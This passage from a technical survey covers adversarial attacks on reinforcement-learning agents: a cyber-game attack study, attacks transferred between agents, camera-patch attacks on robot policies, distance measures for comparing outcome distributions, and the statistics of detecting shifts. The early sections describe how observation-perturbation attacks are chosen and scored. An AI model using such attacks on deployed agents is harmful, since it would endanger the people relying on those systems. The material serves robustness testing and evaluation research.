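Bissey and colleagues also mapped the situations in which the agent is vulnerable. They took the 256 numbers in the last hidden layer of the agent's network at each logged step and used t-SNE to place similar steps close together on a plane. Attacks changed the final number of red nodes more often in the sparse parts of the map than in the dense ones. The researchers suggest that the agent had less practice in the sparse regions during training. This is plausible, but the map shows how common a situation was in the log after training, not during it. Also, t-SNE is a poor guide to density, because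 it tends to spread out tight clusters and squeeze loose ones.

### Would another measure give another ranking?

Bissey and colleagues do not publish a ranking of attacks by win rate or reward, so their experiments do not show that measuring red nodes identifies different attacks than those measures would. They treat a rise in red nodes as a fall in the agent's chance of winning. The two should often go together in this game, because every red node other than R0 stands, directly or indirectly, between the agent and R0. An agent that wins by hacking only undefended nodes has therefore disabled all eight.

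The rankings could still differ. For example, one attack might turn 20% of games from wins with no red nodes left into losses with one left. This would raise the average number of red nodes by 0.2 and cut the win rate by 20 percentage points. A second attack might affect only games the agent would have lost anyway, leaving six red nodes instead of one in 10% of all games. This would raise the average by 0.5 but not change the win rate. The second attack would therefore rank as more harmful than the first by red nodes but less harmful by wins.

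Ranking by reward could give a third order. The game's configuration lists a cost of 2 or 5 for using a hacker and 10 or 20 for losing one. If these costs enter the reward, an attack that made the agent waste moves would reduce its return without saving any red nodes.

Gross and colleagues' comparison of property and reward rankings in Freeway cannot show whether the choice of outcome changes the ranking of attacks either, because the property they chose there was the reward itself. The clearest evidence that the ranking does change still comes from Liu and colleagues' robot experiments.

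### Attacks computed on one agent and used on another

An attacker without access to its target agent may have to design the attack on a similar one. Bissey and colleagues tested this with three A2C agents and two DQN agents, trained with different amounts of randomness in whether hacks and counterattacks succeed. One DQN agent trained without this randomness, and the other was gradually exposed to it.

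Each attack aimed at one of two actions. One was to do nothing. The other was the action that the source agent had used most in lost games relative to won ones:

$$a_{\text{target}} = \arg\max_a \left[U_L(a) - U_W(a)\right]$$

where $U_L(a)$ and $U_W(a)$ are the numbers of times it used action $a$ in losing and winning games. Bissey and colleagues recorded whether the attacked agent changed its action at all, whether it took the target action, and how many of its four hackers followed the target.

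For the A2C agents, the share of attacks that changed the action depended mainly on which agent was under attack, and was roughly the same whichever agent had supplied the attack. Attacks on these agents rarely produced the target action, and those from other agents did so about as often as those computed on the victim. For the DQN agents, attacks computed on the victim produced the target action 45.8% of the time for one agent and 2.3% for the other, while attacks from other agents never did.

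Bissey and colleagues suggest that A2C agents may be more vulnerable to transferred attacks. But the difference could come from the training instead of the algorithm, because the two DQN agents did not have the same training as all three A2C agents. The experiment also did not test random changes to the observation. If random changes worked as well on the A2C agents as transferred attacks, those agents would be sensitive to any disturbance. The 45.8% is hard to interpret without knowing how often that agent took the target action with no attack, since one of the two targets was an action it already used when losing.

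These figures all count changed actions, so the experiment does not test whether property impact transfers, that is, whether an attack designed on one agent leaves more red nodes standing when used on another. Changed actions are a poor substitute, as the results for Broda-Milian and colleagues' battery agent showed. The replay method could test transfer directly by applying the attack to the second agent's logged games, playing each one to the end, and counting the red nodes.

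### The cost of replaying

Replay time is proportional to $L \times N$, where $L$ is the average number of steps left in the episode and $N$ is the number of attacks that change the agent's action enough to warrant a replay. Changing each of 100 components at each of 10,000 logged steps gives a million attacks. If half of them change the action enough and ten steps remain on average, replaying each of those once takes 5 million steps. Replaying each twenty times, to average out chance, takes 100 million. With a thousand steps left on average, it would take 10 billion.

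Bissey and colleagues use stratified sampling to reduce the computation needed. They divide the attacks into groups and simulate a sample from each, so that every group they care about has enough examples. A simple random sample of the same size might include hardly any attacks on a particular component at a particular step.

The tester has to undo this balancing when computing an overall average. Suppose 90% of attacks belong to a group with an average impact of 0.1 and 10% to a group with an average impact of 2. If the tester samples both groups equally, the plain average is 1.05. Weighting each group by its true share of attacks gives the correct average, 0.29.

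Sampling helps much less with combinations of attacks. If ten steps remain after the first attack, an attacker who can change any of 100 components has about 1,000 choices for the second, and each choice needs its own replay. Bissey and colleagues therefore tested only single attacks.

### What a single attack can miss

Attacking an agent at a single well-chosen step is sometimes enough to do lasting damage. *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a method that picks the steps where an attack would do the most long-term damage. The method needed only one step in the driving simulator TORCS and two in Pong and Breakout, compared with 25% of all steps in earlier work.

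In other tasks the damage builds up. Wu and colleagues measured this in 2026, in the closest later work to the MITRE method, although they do not cite it. They attacked robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These policies learned from demonstrations rather than rewards, but replaying works the same way for any fixed policy. Wu and colleagues placed a patch of 50 by 50 pixels in the camera images, removed it after a set time, let the robot continue from the state it had reached, and recorded whether it still completed its task in the remaining steps.

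They also ask whether the patch does more damage than other errors of the same size. In one control, they push the robot's movements in one random direction throughout the episode, with errors the same size as those the patch caused. The table shows how often the robot went on to complete its task. The onset is the moment when the patch first has a sustained effect on the robot's actions, and each block of actions lasts 0.4 seconds.

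| Blocks of actions since onset | Long tasks, patch | Long tasks, matched errors | Goal tasks, patch | Goal tasks, matched errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.9% | 92.2% | 96.8% | 100.0% |
| 1 | 70.7% | 96.0% | 93.5% | 96.7% |
| 2 | 64.9% | 94.6% | 75.0% | 92.4% |
| 5 | 36.2% | 87.0% | 39.3% | 85.4% |

The unattacked robot completed its task in all of these episodes. On the goal tasks, a one-block attack did almost no lasting damage. After five blocks, or two seconds, the robot failed in most episodes. On the long tasks, the gap between the patch and the matched errors after five blocks was 50.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 37.7 to 62.3). No object left the workspace in any run, and every failure came from running out of steps, so the robot might have completed some of these tasks with more time.

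The MITRE experiments have no control like the matched errors, so some of the rise in red nodes might have followed any change of action in the middle of a game, even one not caused by an attack. Replacing the agent's action with a random one at the same step and continuing the game would show how much the attack added.

### Deciding which attacks are realistic

Bissey and colleagues limit their attacks with three criteria. The altered observation must be one that could occur in the game. The change must resemble a plausible sensor fault and ideally affect only a few components. Severe attacks, which would greatly change what an expert human would do, should be rare within an episode.

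The game's rules determine most of the first criterion, but the other two depend on judgement. Changing one number at a time is a reasonable model of a faulty sensor, but an intruder with access to the agent's data feed could probably change several at once. The most damaging combination might not include the number that does the most damage when changed alone.

The expert standard is useful for finding avoidable mistakes. Bissey and colleagues give the example of changing whether one red node appears to defend another when the agent has already hacked at least one of them. The link no longer matters, so a good player would ignore the change. If the agent changes its action anyway, the tester has found a fault in the policy without hiding anything important from it. CyberStrike is simple enough for people to agree on such cases. In a power grid or a hospital, experts might disagree about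 the right action even with accurate information.

All the MITRE results also come from one version of one small game. The network is fixed, and training varied only how often hacks and counterattacks succeed, so an agent could memorize the positions of particular nodes. The link between R3 and R2 may not be as important in a network with a different layout. Later attack tools have not resolved this limitation. Guo and colleagues' 2026 search covers many more environments, but it scores attacks mainly by lost return.

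## Measuring the distance between two outcome distributions

An attack's whole effect on a yes-or-no property is the change in one probability. A delay in minutes can take many values, so a tester has to compare two whole distributions, and the available measures can disagree widely. The delivery agent described earlier is usually on time, but has a 20% chance of being 5 minutes late, which the attack replaces with a 2% chance of being 50 minutes late. The distance between these two delay distributions ranges from zero to infinity, depending on the measure.

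Let $p(x)$ be the probability that a delivery is exactly $x$ minutes late without the attack, and $q(x)$ the probability with it. Let $F(x)$ and $G(x)$ be the corresponding probabilities that the delivery is at most $x$ minutes late. At $x = 0$, $F$ is 0.80 and $G$ is 0.98. From 5 minutes up to 50, $F$ is 1 and $G$ is still 0.98.

### Averages and probabilities

The difference of means is

$$\sum_x x\,q(x) - \sum_x x\,p(x)$$

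The difference in means is measured in minutes and is positive when the attack makes deliveries later on average. Here both means are 1 minute, so the difference is 0. This measure does not detect changes that leave the mean the same.

Total variation distance adds up the changes in probability and halves the sum:

$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |p(x) - q(x)|$$

The attack raises the probability of being on time by 0.18, lowers that of a 5-minute delay by 0.20 and raises that of a 50-minute delay by 0.02. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute values of these changes, which is 0.20. It has no units and always lies between 0 and 1. If a delivery can cost the company anything from 0 to 100 euros, a distance of 0.20 means that the attack can change the average cost by at most 20 euros, however the cost depends on the delay. In *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*,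 a review of ten such measures, Gibbs and Su (2002) give this link to average losses as one use of total variation.

Total variation ignores how far apart two delays are, so it can make a trivial change look large. Suppose deliveries are exactly 0, 10 or 20 minutes late and an attack adds one second to each delay. The two distributions then have no delays in common, so the distance is 1, the maximum. A tester can avoid this by grouping delays into bins, such as 0 to 5 minutes, but the result then depends on where the bins start and end.

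The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic needs no bins. It is the largest gap between the two cumulative curves:

$$\mathrm{KS} = \max_x |F(x) - G(x)|$$

The statistic also has no units and lies between 0 and 1. The gap is 0.18 at zero minutes and 0.02 between 5 and 50 minutes, so the statistic is 0.18. Only the largest gap counts, so the long delays have no effect on it. If the attack had made the agent more punctual, with 98% of deliveries on time and 2% of them 5 minutes late, the statistic would also be 0.18. Gibbs and Su point out that stretching the scale doesn't change the statistic, as long as the values stay in the same order.

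### Ratios of probabilities

The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares probabilities by their ratio:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_x q(x)\,\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

It is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. It is infinite here because 50-minute delays occur only under attack. Swapping $p$ and $q$ usually changes the value, but here it stays infinite because 5-minute delays occur only without an attack.

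The divergence measures the average evidence per delivery that an attack is under way, for someone who knows both distributions. It is infinite here because the unattacked agent is never 50 minutes late, so a single such delay would prove there was an attack. The divergence is less useful as a measure of damage. If the unattacked agent were 50 minutes late once in a million deliveries, $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$ would be 0.40 nats. If it were that late once in a billion, the divergence would be 0.54 nats, though the customers' experience would be practically the same.

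The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids infinite values by comparing each distribution with their average, $m = (p + q)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JS} = \frac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \frac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, m)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric and never exceeds $\ln 2$, or about 0.693 nats. For the delivery agent it is about 0.081 nats. Both divergences, like total variation, are unaffected by how far apart the delays are.

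Ignoring the order of outcomes is no drawback for categories without an order, such as the district where a late delivery occurs. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, which uses ratios of probabilities, can then reveal a concentration that total variation misses. Suppose late deliveries are normally spread evenly across ten districts. One attack sends 60% of them to a single district and 10% to each of four others. A second attack sends 20% to each of five districts. Gibbs and Su use the same numbers in an abstract example. Total variation from the even spread is 0.5 for both attacks, but the Kullback-Leibler divergence is 1.075 nats for the first and 0.693 nats for the second.

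### Measures in minutes

The Wasserstein distance is the area between the two cumulative curves:

$$W = \int |F(x) - G(x)|\,dx = 0.18 \times 5 + 0.02 \times 45 = 1.8 \text{ minutes}$$

The Wasserstein distance is also the least average distance over which probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The plan with the least average movement takes the 0.20 of probability at 5 minutes and moves 0.18 of it to 0 minutes and 0.02 to 50 minutes. *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the measure as having the form of mass times distance, so a small shift in many outcomes can count the same as a large shift in a few. An attack that makes every delivery 1.8 minutes later has the same Wasserstein distance as one that makes one delivery in a thousand 30 hours later.

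The tail average keeps only the worst outcomes. For a worst fraction $\beta$, it is

$$\mathrm{Tail}_\beta = \frac{1}{\beta}\int_{1-\beta}^{1} F^{-1}(t)\,dt$$

where $F^{-1}(t)$ is the delay that a share $t$ of deliveries do not exceed. For the attacked agent, $G$ replaces $F$. The worst 5% of unattacked deliveries are all 5 minutes late, so their average is 5. The worst 5% under attack consist of the 2% that are 50 minutes late and another 3% that are on time, so the average is $0.02 \times 50 / 0.05 = 20$ minutes.

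The tail average leaves out everything outside the tail, including the extra deliveries that arrive on time. It also depends on the cut-off. In the earlier example, the increase is 15 minutes for the worst 5% but zero for the worst 20%. The tail average can increase a lot even when the Wasserstein distance is small, because it can change by as much as $W/\beta$. With $W = 1.8$ and $\beta = 0.05$, that limit is 36 minutes.

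### Maximum mean discrepancy

The maximum mean discrepancy, which Broda-Milian and colleagues used to compare true and false sensor readings, starts from a kernel, a function $k$ that gives the similarity of two values. *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) writes its square as

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(X, X')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(X, Y)] + \mathbb{E}[k(Y, Y')]$$

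Here $X$ and $X'$ are independent delays without the attack, and $Y$ and $Y'$ are independent delays under attack. The result is large when delays from different distributions differ more than delays from the same distribution do.

A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, $k(x,y) = \exp(-(x-y)^2/2\sigma^2)$, which makes the result unitless. The width $\sigma$ determines which differences affect the result. For the delivery agent, the discrepancy is 0.27 with a width of 1 minute, 0.17 with 5 minutes and 0.014 with 50 minutes. A narrow kernel gives nearly the same value for all gaps much longer than $\sigma$, while a wide one barely distinguishes being on time from being 5 minutes late.

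Researchers often set the kernel's width to the median distance between pairs of samples, according to *Finite-Sample Unbiased Variance of MMD under Unbalanced Sampling* (2026). This rule fails here because about 80% of pairs in an equal mixture of attacked and unattacked deliveries have exactly the same delay, so the median distance is zero and the kernel would divide by zero. The same will happen with any property that usually takes one value, such as a count of collisions.

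The choice of kernel can also hide a shift completely. With the linear kernel, $k(x,y) = xy$, the discrepancy is the absolute difference of means, which is 0 for the delivery agent. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) gives the linear kernel as an example of a kernel that cannot distinguish every pair of different distributions, whereas the Gaussian kernel can.

### Why the measures disagree

Changing the length of the rare delay, while keeping its probability at 0.02, shows which measures respond to it.

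| Measure | Rare delay of 6 minutes | 50 minutes | 500 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means (minutes) | −0.88 | 0 | +9 |
| Total variation | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Kullback-Leibler, either direction (nats) | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Jensen-Shannon (nats) | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Wasserstein (minutes) | 0.92 | 1.8 | 10.8 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy, width 5 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
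| Change in average of worst 5% (minutes) | −2.6 | +15 | +195 |

Four of the measures stay the same whether the unlucky customer waits six minutes or more than eight hours. The maximum mean discrepancy barely changes, because a delay of 50 minutes is already many kernel widths from the other delays.

There is a common formula behind several of these measures. *Fundamentals of Stein's method* (2011) writes the Kolmogorov-Smirnov, total variation and Wasserstein distances as

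$$\sup_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \left|\,\mathbb{E}[h(Y)] - \mathbb{E}[h(X)]\,\right|$$

Each function $h$ assigns a score to every delay. The formula gives the largest change that the attack causes in the average score, over all functions in the set $\mathcal{H}$. For the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the score is 1 for delays up to some threshold and 0 beyond it. For total variation, it is 1 on any chosen set of delays and 0 elsewhere. For the Wasserstein distance, the score may change by at most 1 per minute of delay. The maximum mean discrepancy has the same form, and its kernel determines the set of functions.

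A tester who does not know the exact cost of a delay can therefore choose a measure by deciding which costs are possible. If an extra minute never changes the cost by more than one euro, the attack changes the average cost by at most 1.80 euros. The cost rule that reaches this maximum is $h(x) = |x - 5|$, which suits only a customer who wants the delivery exactly 5 minutes late. Real customers prefer earlier deliveries, so the limit for them is lower.

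### Whether the change is for the better

None of these distances shows whether an attack made outcomes better or worse. The total variation, Kolmogorov-Smirnov, Jensen-Shannon, Wasserstein and maximum mean discrepancy values would be the same if the attack had replaced the 50-minute delays with 5-minute ones instead of the reverse. The Kullback-Leibler divergence depends on the order of its arguments, but it doesn't show which distribution is worse in either order.

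The difference of means and the change in the tail average have signs, and a tester can also split the Wasserstein distance into two signed parts. Where $F$ is above $G$, the attack has made delays longer than $x$ more likely. Where $G$ is above $F$, it has made them less likely. The two areas are

$$W_{\text{later}} = \int \max(0, F - G)\,dx = 0.02 \times 45 = 0.9$$

$$W_{\text{earlier}} = \int \max(0, G - F)\,dx = 0.18 \times 5 = 0.9$$

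The sum of $W_{\text{later}}$ and $W_{\text{earlier}}$ is the Wasserstein distance, and $W_{\text{later}} - W_{\text{earlier}}$ is the difference of means. This attack left the mean unchanged because the two parts were equal. For any cost that never falls as the delay grows, and rises by at most one euro per minute, the attack changes the average cost by between −0.90 and +0.90 euros.

A tester can sometimes tell that an attack made outcomes worse without knowing the cost of each delay. The attacked distribution is worse by first-order stochastic dominance if $G(x) \leq F(x)$ at every $x$, with a strict inequality somewhere. The delay is then at least as likely to exceed any given threshold as it was before the attack, so the average cost cannot fall for anyone who prefers earlier deliveries. The delivery agent's curves cross, so first-order dominance cannot rank its two distributions.

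Second-order dominance applies to people for whom each extra minute costs at least as much as the one before. (For costs, mathematicians also call it the increasing convex order.) The test compares the average number of minutes beyond every threshold $t$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0, Y - t)] \geq \mathbb{E}[\max(0, X - t)] \quad \text{for all } t$$

At $t = 0$ both sides are 1 minute. At $t = 5$, the attacked side is 0.9 and the unattacked side is 0. The attacked side is never smaller, so the attack is at least as bad for everyone with costs of this kind, including the hospital that can tolerate a short delay but not a long one. Checking this condition is equivalent to comparing the tail averages at every fraction, so the tester does not have to choose a cut-off.

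It does not cover a customer who mainly cares whether a delivery is late, not how late it is. If the company pays one euro for each late delivery, however late, the attack cuts the average payment from 20 cents to 2 cents per delivery. That customer and the hospital disagree about whether the attack did harm, and comparing the two distributions cannot settle their disagreement.

### Several properties at once

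Measuring each property separately can miss a change in how the properties occur together. Suppose that, with or without an attack, a fifth of deliveries carry blood and a fifth arrive late. Lateness is unrelated to the cargo when there is no attack, but under attack the late deliveries are exactly the ones carrying blood.

| Delivery | Probability, no attack | Probability, attacked |
|---|---|---|
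| Blood, late | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Blood, on time | 0.16 | 0 |
| Other cargo, late | 0.16 | 0 |
| Other cargo, on time | 0.64 | 0.80 |

In both cases, 20% of deliveries are late and 20% carry blood, so every distance and signed difference between the separate distributions is zero. But all the blood now arrives late. The total variation distance between the joint distributions, which cover all four combinations of timing and cargo, is 0.32.

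A tester who thought to track "blood arrives late" as a single property would see it rise from 4% to 20%. Comparing the joint distributions finds the shift without anyone naming that combination, although the tester must still have recorded both properties. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of properties. Ten yes-or-no properties have 1,024 combinations, many of which will be too rare to estimate well.

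Adding up the separate distances does not solve the problem. Gibbs and Su note that the Kullback-Leibler divergence between joint distributions is the sum of the separate divergences when the properties are independent. Here the attack has made the properties dependent, and the sum is zero even though the joint distributions differ.

The Wasserstein distance needs a common scale for numerical properties, such as how many minutes of delay count as much as one kilowatt-hour of electricity. Designers face the same difficulty when they combine goals into one reward. The maximum mean discrepancy can also handle several numbers at once, but its kernel also requires weighting the properties against each other. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, in the form given above, applies to only one number at a time.

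### Measures in published attack studies

Most attack studies report a difference in means, usually of the return. Liu et al. and Fan et al. also report the mean safety cost, because the attacks they studied can raise it without lowering the return. Reporting both means is much better than reporting one, but it would not reveal the shift from frequent short delays to rare long ones.

Gross and colleagues chose the absolute difference between two probabilities because they considered a drop in reward too general for an attacker who targets a specific safety requirement. Bissey and colleagues kept the sign of the difference to show the direction of the change.

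For numerical properties, Bissey and colleagues also suggest counting only changes above a threshold. They average over all combinations of attacked and unattacked runs, and with this approach the threshold reverses the result for the delivery agent. Without a threshold, an attacked delivery and an unattacked one differ in delay 21.6% of the time, but two unattacked deliveries differ 32% of the time, so the attack appears to have less effect than no attack. If only gaps of more than 10 minutes count, the figures become 2% and 0%, which correctly shows the danger the attack adds.

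The two distances set minimums for the differences between paired runs. Gibbs and Su give total variation as the smallest possible probability that two paired values differ, over all ways of pairing the two distributions. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest possible average gap between paired values. So in any set of paired runs large enough to ignore chance, the attack must change at least 20% of the agent's delays, and the average size of the change over all deliveries must be at least 1.8 minutes.

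Researchers mostly apply the more elaborate measures to quantities other than outcomes. Duan and colleagues applied the Bhattacharyya distance to action probabilities, and tried the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the Jensen-Shannon divergence and a second-order Wasserstein distance as alternatives. A baseline in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* similarly maximises the change in the agents' actions, and is not designed to raise the safety cost or preserve the reward.

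Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, define their error as the expected return without an attack minus the expected return with it, for the same policy. Their training method reduces a term $\delta$, which adds up the reward differences that arise because the agent mistakes one state for another. They prove that the remaining part of the error is at most

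$$\frac{\gamma K \,\Xi}{1 - \gamma}$$

where $K$ is the highest expected return from any state and $\Xi$ limits a total variation distance. That distance is between the next states that would follow if the agent's observation were true and the observations it will actually receive. The paper assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ the value of $K$ can be as high as 100 and the bound as high as $9{,}900\,\Xi$. The error itself cannot exceed 100, so in that case the bound is informative only when $\Xi$ is below about 0.01. An appendix replaces total variation with the Wasserstein distance.

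Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025), in *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, apply the Wasserstein distance to an agent's learning errors, the gaps between its successive estimates of future reward. The agent flies a drone past moving obstacles while an attacker falsifies the drone's satellite positioning data. They train the agent against increasingly strong attacks, and at each stage they keep the distribution of its learning errors close to that of the previous stage so that it does not forget what it learned.

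They also report that, under a fixed false position, their agent completed 99% to 100% of its missions, compared with 20% to 24% for the best agent trained with an existing robust method. An agent with no special training did better than those robust agents, but much worse than theirs. When the false position lured the drone towards obstacles, their agent's median number of steps to complete a mission was up to 22% lower than that of the best robust agent. Success rates and medians are easy to understand, but a median can hide rare disasters even more than a mean can. For example, the delivery agent's median delay is zero with and without the attack.

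Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2021) compared whole distributions of predicted return in their study of training, *Exploring the Training Robustness of Distributional Reinforcement Learning against Noisy State Observations*. They used the Wasserstein distance to prove that learning converges when observations are noisy and the number of states is finite. For neural networks, they argued that a loss based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence keeps training stable because its gradient stays bounded however large the noise is. This is a good reason to train with the divergence, but it doesn't show whether the divergence measures damage well.

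### Choosing a measure

The choice of distance depends on the type of property and what the tester wants to know. Gibbs and Su recommend looking at more than one measure, since each can reveal something the others don't. For the delivery agent, the two parts of the Wasserstein distance and a few tail averages would describe the shift much better than any single distance.

| Property | Question | Measure |
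|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, such as a collision | How much more or less likely did it become? | Both probabilities and their signed difference |
| Categories without an order, such as districts | How much probability changed category? | Total variation |
| Categories without an order | Did outcomes become concentrated in a few categories? | Kullback-Leibler, or Jensen-Shannon if some categories have zero probability |
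| A number whose cost is proportional to its size, such as electricity bought at a fixed price | How much did the average cost change? | Difference of means |
| A number on any scale that preserves order | What is the largest change in the chance of staying within a limit? | Kolmogorov-Smirnov |
| A number with meaningful units, such as minutes | How far did outcomes move, and in which direction? | Wasserstein distance, split into its two signed parts |
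| A number with rare, severe values | How much worse did the worst cases become? | Tail average at several fractions chosen beforehand |
| A number of which everyone wants less | Is the attacked distribution worse whatever the exact cost? | First-order dominance, or second-order if extra units cost more and more |
| Any property with known distributions | How quickly could an observer of outcomes detect the attack? | Kullback-Leibler, attacked distribution first |
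| Several yes-or-no properties or categories | Did the combinations change? | Total variation between joint distributions |
| Several numbers | Did the joint distribution change in any way? | Maximum mean discrepancy with a Gaussian kernel and a stated width |

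## What a measured shift does and does not establish

All these measures assume that the probabilities are known. A tester who cannot calculate them exactly has to estimate them from a sample of episodes, usually under one or two attacks. How much the tester can then conclude about the agent depends on how many episodes the sample contains, how many properties are compared and which attacks are tried.

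### Rare outcomes

A small test can easily miss a rare outcome, such as the delivery agent's long delays. If an agent under attack has a 2% chance of a collision in each episode, the probability of no collision in 30 independent episodes is $0.98^{30} \approx 0.55$. The tester needs 149 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one collision.

If $n$ episodes contain no collision, the upper 95% confidence limit on the collision probability is the $p$ that solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, roughly $3/n$. Thirty episodes without a collision are therefore compatible with a collision rate of almost 10%, and 300 with a rate of 1%. The wheeled robot that Fan and colleagues attacked stayed on its track in all 20 unattacked runs, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. This uncertainty hardly affects their result, because the robot left the track in nearly all the attacked runs.

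Measuring a small shift takes far more episodes than seeing one event. If an attack raises the collision rate from 2% to 4%, the tester needs about 1,100 attacked episodes and as many unattacked ones for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level. Even the 600 episodes behind each of Mohan and colleagues' figures would be too few.

All these numbers hold only if the episodes are independent. A thousand steps of one drive are not a thousand independent episodes, and neither are a thousand runs of the same recorded year with little variation between them.

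### Distances above zero when nothing has changed

When a tester estimates a signed difference, such as the change in average delay, chance pushes the estimate up as often as down. A distance cannot be negative, so when the true distance is zero, chance can only push the estimate up. *The Earth Moves, But So Does the Bias* (Hung, 2026) examines this problem for the Wasserstein distance, which political scientists use to compare the opinions of voters and their representatives.

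The delivery agent shows how the bias arises. Without an attack, it is 5 minutes late 20% of the time. Two samples of 50 unattacked deliveries might contain 12 and 8 late ones, which gives a Wasserstein distance of $0.08 \times 5 = 0.4$ minutes, although the true distance is zero. The distance between two such samples averages about 0.32 minutes, and it falls to about 0.03 minutes with 5,000 deliveries in each.

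The bias is worse when the tester compares several properties jointly. Halving the typical error takes four times as many episodes for one continuous property. According to the convergence rates that Hung cites, it can take $2^6 = 64$ times as many for six properties together.

Some researchers use the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the observed ones, to put an uncertainty range on the Wasserstein distance. Because the observed samples already differ by chance, the new samples reproduce that difference. *Inference for Empirical Wasserstein Distances on Finite Spaces* (2016) shows that the simplest form of the bootstrap fails for this distance.

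Hung recommends a permutation test, which measures how large the distance tends to be when only chance is at work:

1. Compute the distance $W_{\text{obs}}$ between the attacked and unattacked outcomes.
2. Put all the outcomes in one pool.
3. Divide the pool at random into two groups of the original sizes, and compute the distance between them.
4. Repeat step 3 many times, say $B = 500$.
5. Count the random divisions whose distance is at least $W_{\text{obs}}$, and call this number $k$.

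The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

If 4 of the 500 random divisions give a distance at least as large as the observed one, $p$ is $5/501$, or about 0.01. In Hung's simulations with no real difference, the test's false positive rate was 4.4% to 5.1%, close to the intended 5%.

The test often misses small shifts. When Hung shifted one group by 5% of the range in each of two dimensions, the test detected the shift in 25% of simulations. It detected a 10% shift in 83%. A tester who finds no significant shift has therefore not shown that the attack had no effect.

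A small p-value doesn't measure the size of the shift either. Hung suggests subtracting the average distance between the random groups from the observed distance, but only as a rough description, because the result is a biased estimate of the true distance.

The tester also has to shuffle the data in the units it was collected in. If one episode contains several deliveries, they should stay together, as Hung advises keeping all of a survey respondent's answers together. With paired runs, the tester should swap the labels "attacked" and "unattacked" within each pair.

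### What pairing can and cannot improve

Pairing can make an estimated average difference much more precise by cancelling the luck that two runs share. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* compares a simulated economy with and without a universal basic income, using 22 seeds. The results with and without the income had correlations between 0.68 and 0.99. In one comparison, the income reduced a measure of wealth inequality by 0.039. The 95% interval for the change excluded zero with pairing (−0.052 to −0.027) but included it when the analysis treated the same 44 runs as unrelated (−0.097 to 0.018).

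Pairing does not always reduce variance, and *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) gives a counterexample. Pairing also helps little with a disaster that happens only under attack. If the unattacked agent never collides, its collision outcomes don't vary, so all the uncertainty comes from the attacked runs. Pairing doesn't reduce the 149 episodes needed to see a 2% event either.

An attack that adds random noise can undo the pairing if it draws the noise from the simulator's random number generator. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends separate generators for the agent and the environment, and the attack should have its own too.

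### Testing many properties

Testing 20 independent properties at the 5% level gives a $1 - 0.95^{20} = 64\%$ chance of at least one false alarm, up from 34% with eight. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% among the properties and require $p \leq 0.0025$ for each. This roughly doubles the number of episodes needed to detect a given shift. It also requires more random divisions in the permutation test, because with only 100 the smallest possible p-value is $1/101$ and no property could meet the threshold.

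Properties are rarely independent. For example, a late delivery may also use more fuel. The tester can account for this by keeping each episode's properties together when shuffling and recording the largest standardised distance across all properties after each shuffle. A property then counts as shifted only if its own standardised distance exceeds 95% of these maxima. When properties are correlated, this test is less strict than dividing the 5% among them.

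Ranking attacks creates a similar problem. Bissey and colleagues ranked 100 components of an observation by how much damage attacking each one caused. If none of the attacks had any effect and the estimates were independent, the largest of the 100 would still average about 2.5 standard errors above zero. A tester should measure the top attack again on new episodes before reporting its impact.

### Following performance over time

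Averaging return over all attacked episodes can hide a gradual decline. *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with three imaginary agents that have the same average return, one of which starts well and steadily gets worse. The paper proposes tracking performance from episode to episode, with one method for testers who control when an attack starts and another for those who don't.

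In the controlled method, the agent plays normally for a while and the attack then begins. A second run uses the same seeds but has no attack. The effect is the difference-in-differences,

$$(A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

where $A$ is the average performance in the run with the attack and $C$ is the average in the control run. In a deterministic environment with fixed seeds, the two runs are identical before the attack, so the formula reduces to $A_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{after}}$. The researchers plot the raw scores, the difference at each episode and the running total of the differences.

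When the tester doesn't control the timing, Fujimoto and colleagues use Holt's damped method to fit a trend to the observed scores and extend it over the next 100 episodes. The method gives recent scores more weight and gradually flattens the trend. They then compute a 99% prediction interval, a range around the forecast meant to contain 99% of future scores. They chose 99% because 95% intervals from this method tend to be too narrow. They count one agent as significantly better than another if its forecast is higher and the two intervals don't overlap.

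They used the fast gradient sign method to attack agents trained with A2C and PPO on nine Atari games. Each agent played 100 games for each of ten seeds, and in the controlled tests the attack began at the 50th game. Scores generally fell as $\epsilon$ grew, and differed clearly from the baseline when $\epsilon$ was 0.5 or more. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as in Huang and colleagues' tests, an $\epsilon$ of 0.5 is half the full range, so these attacks were not subtle.

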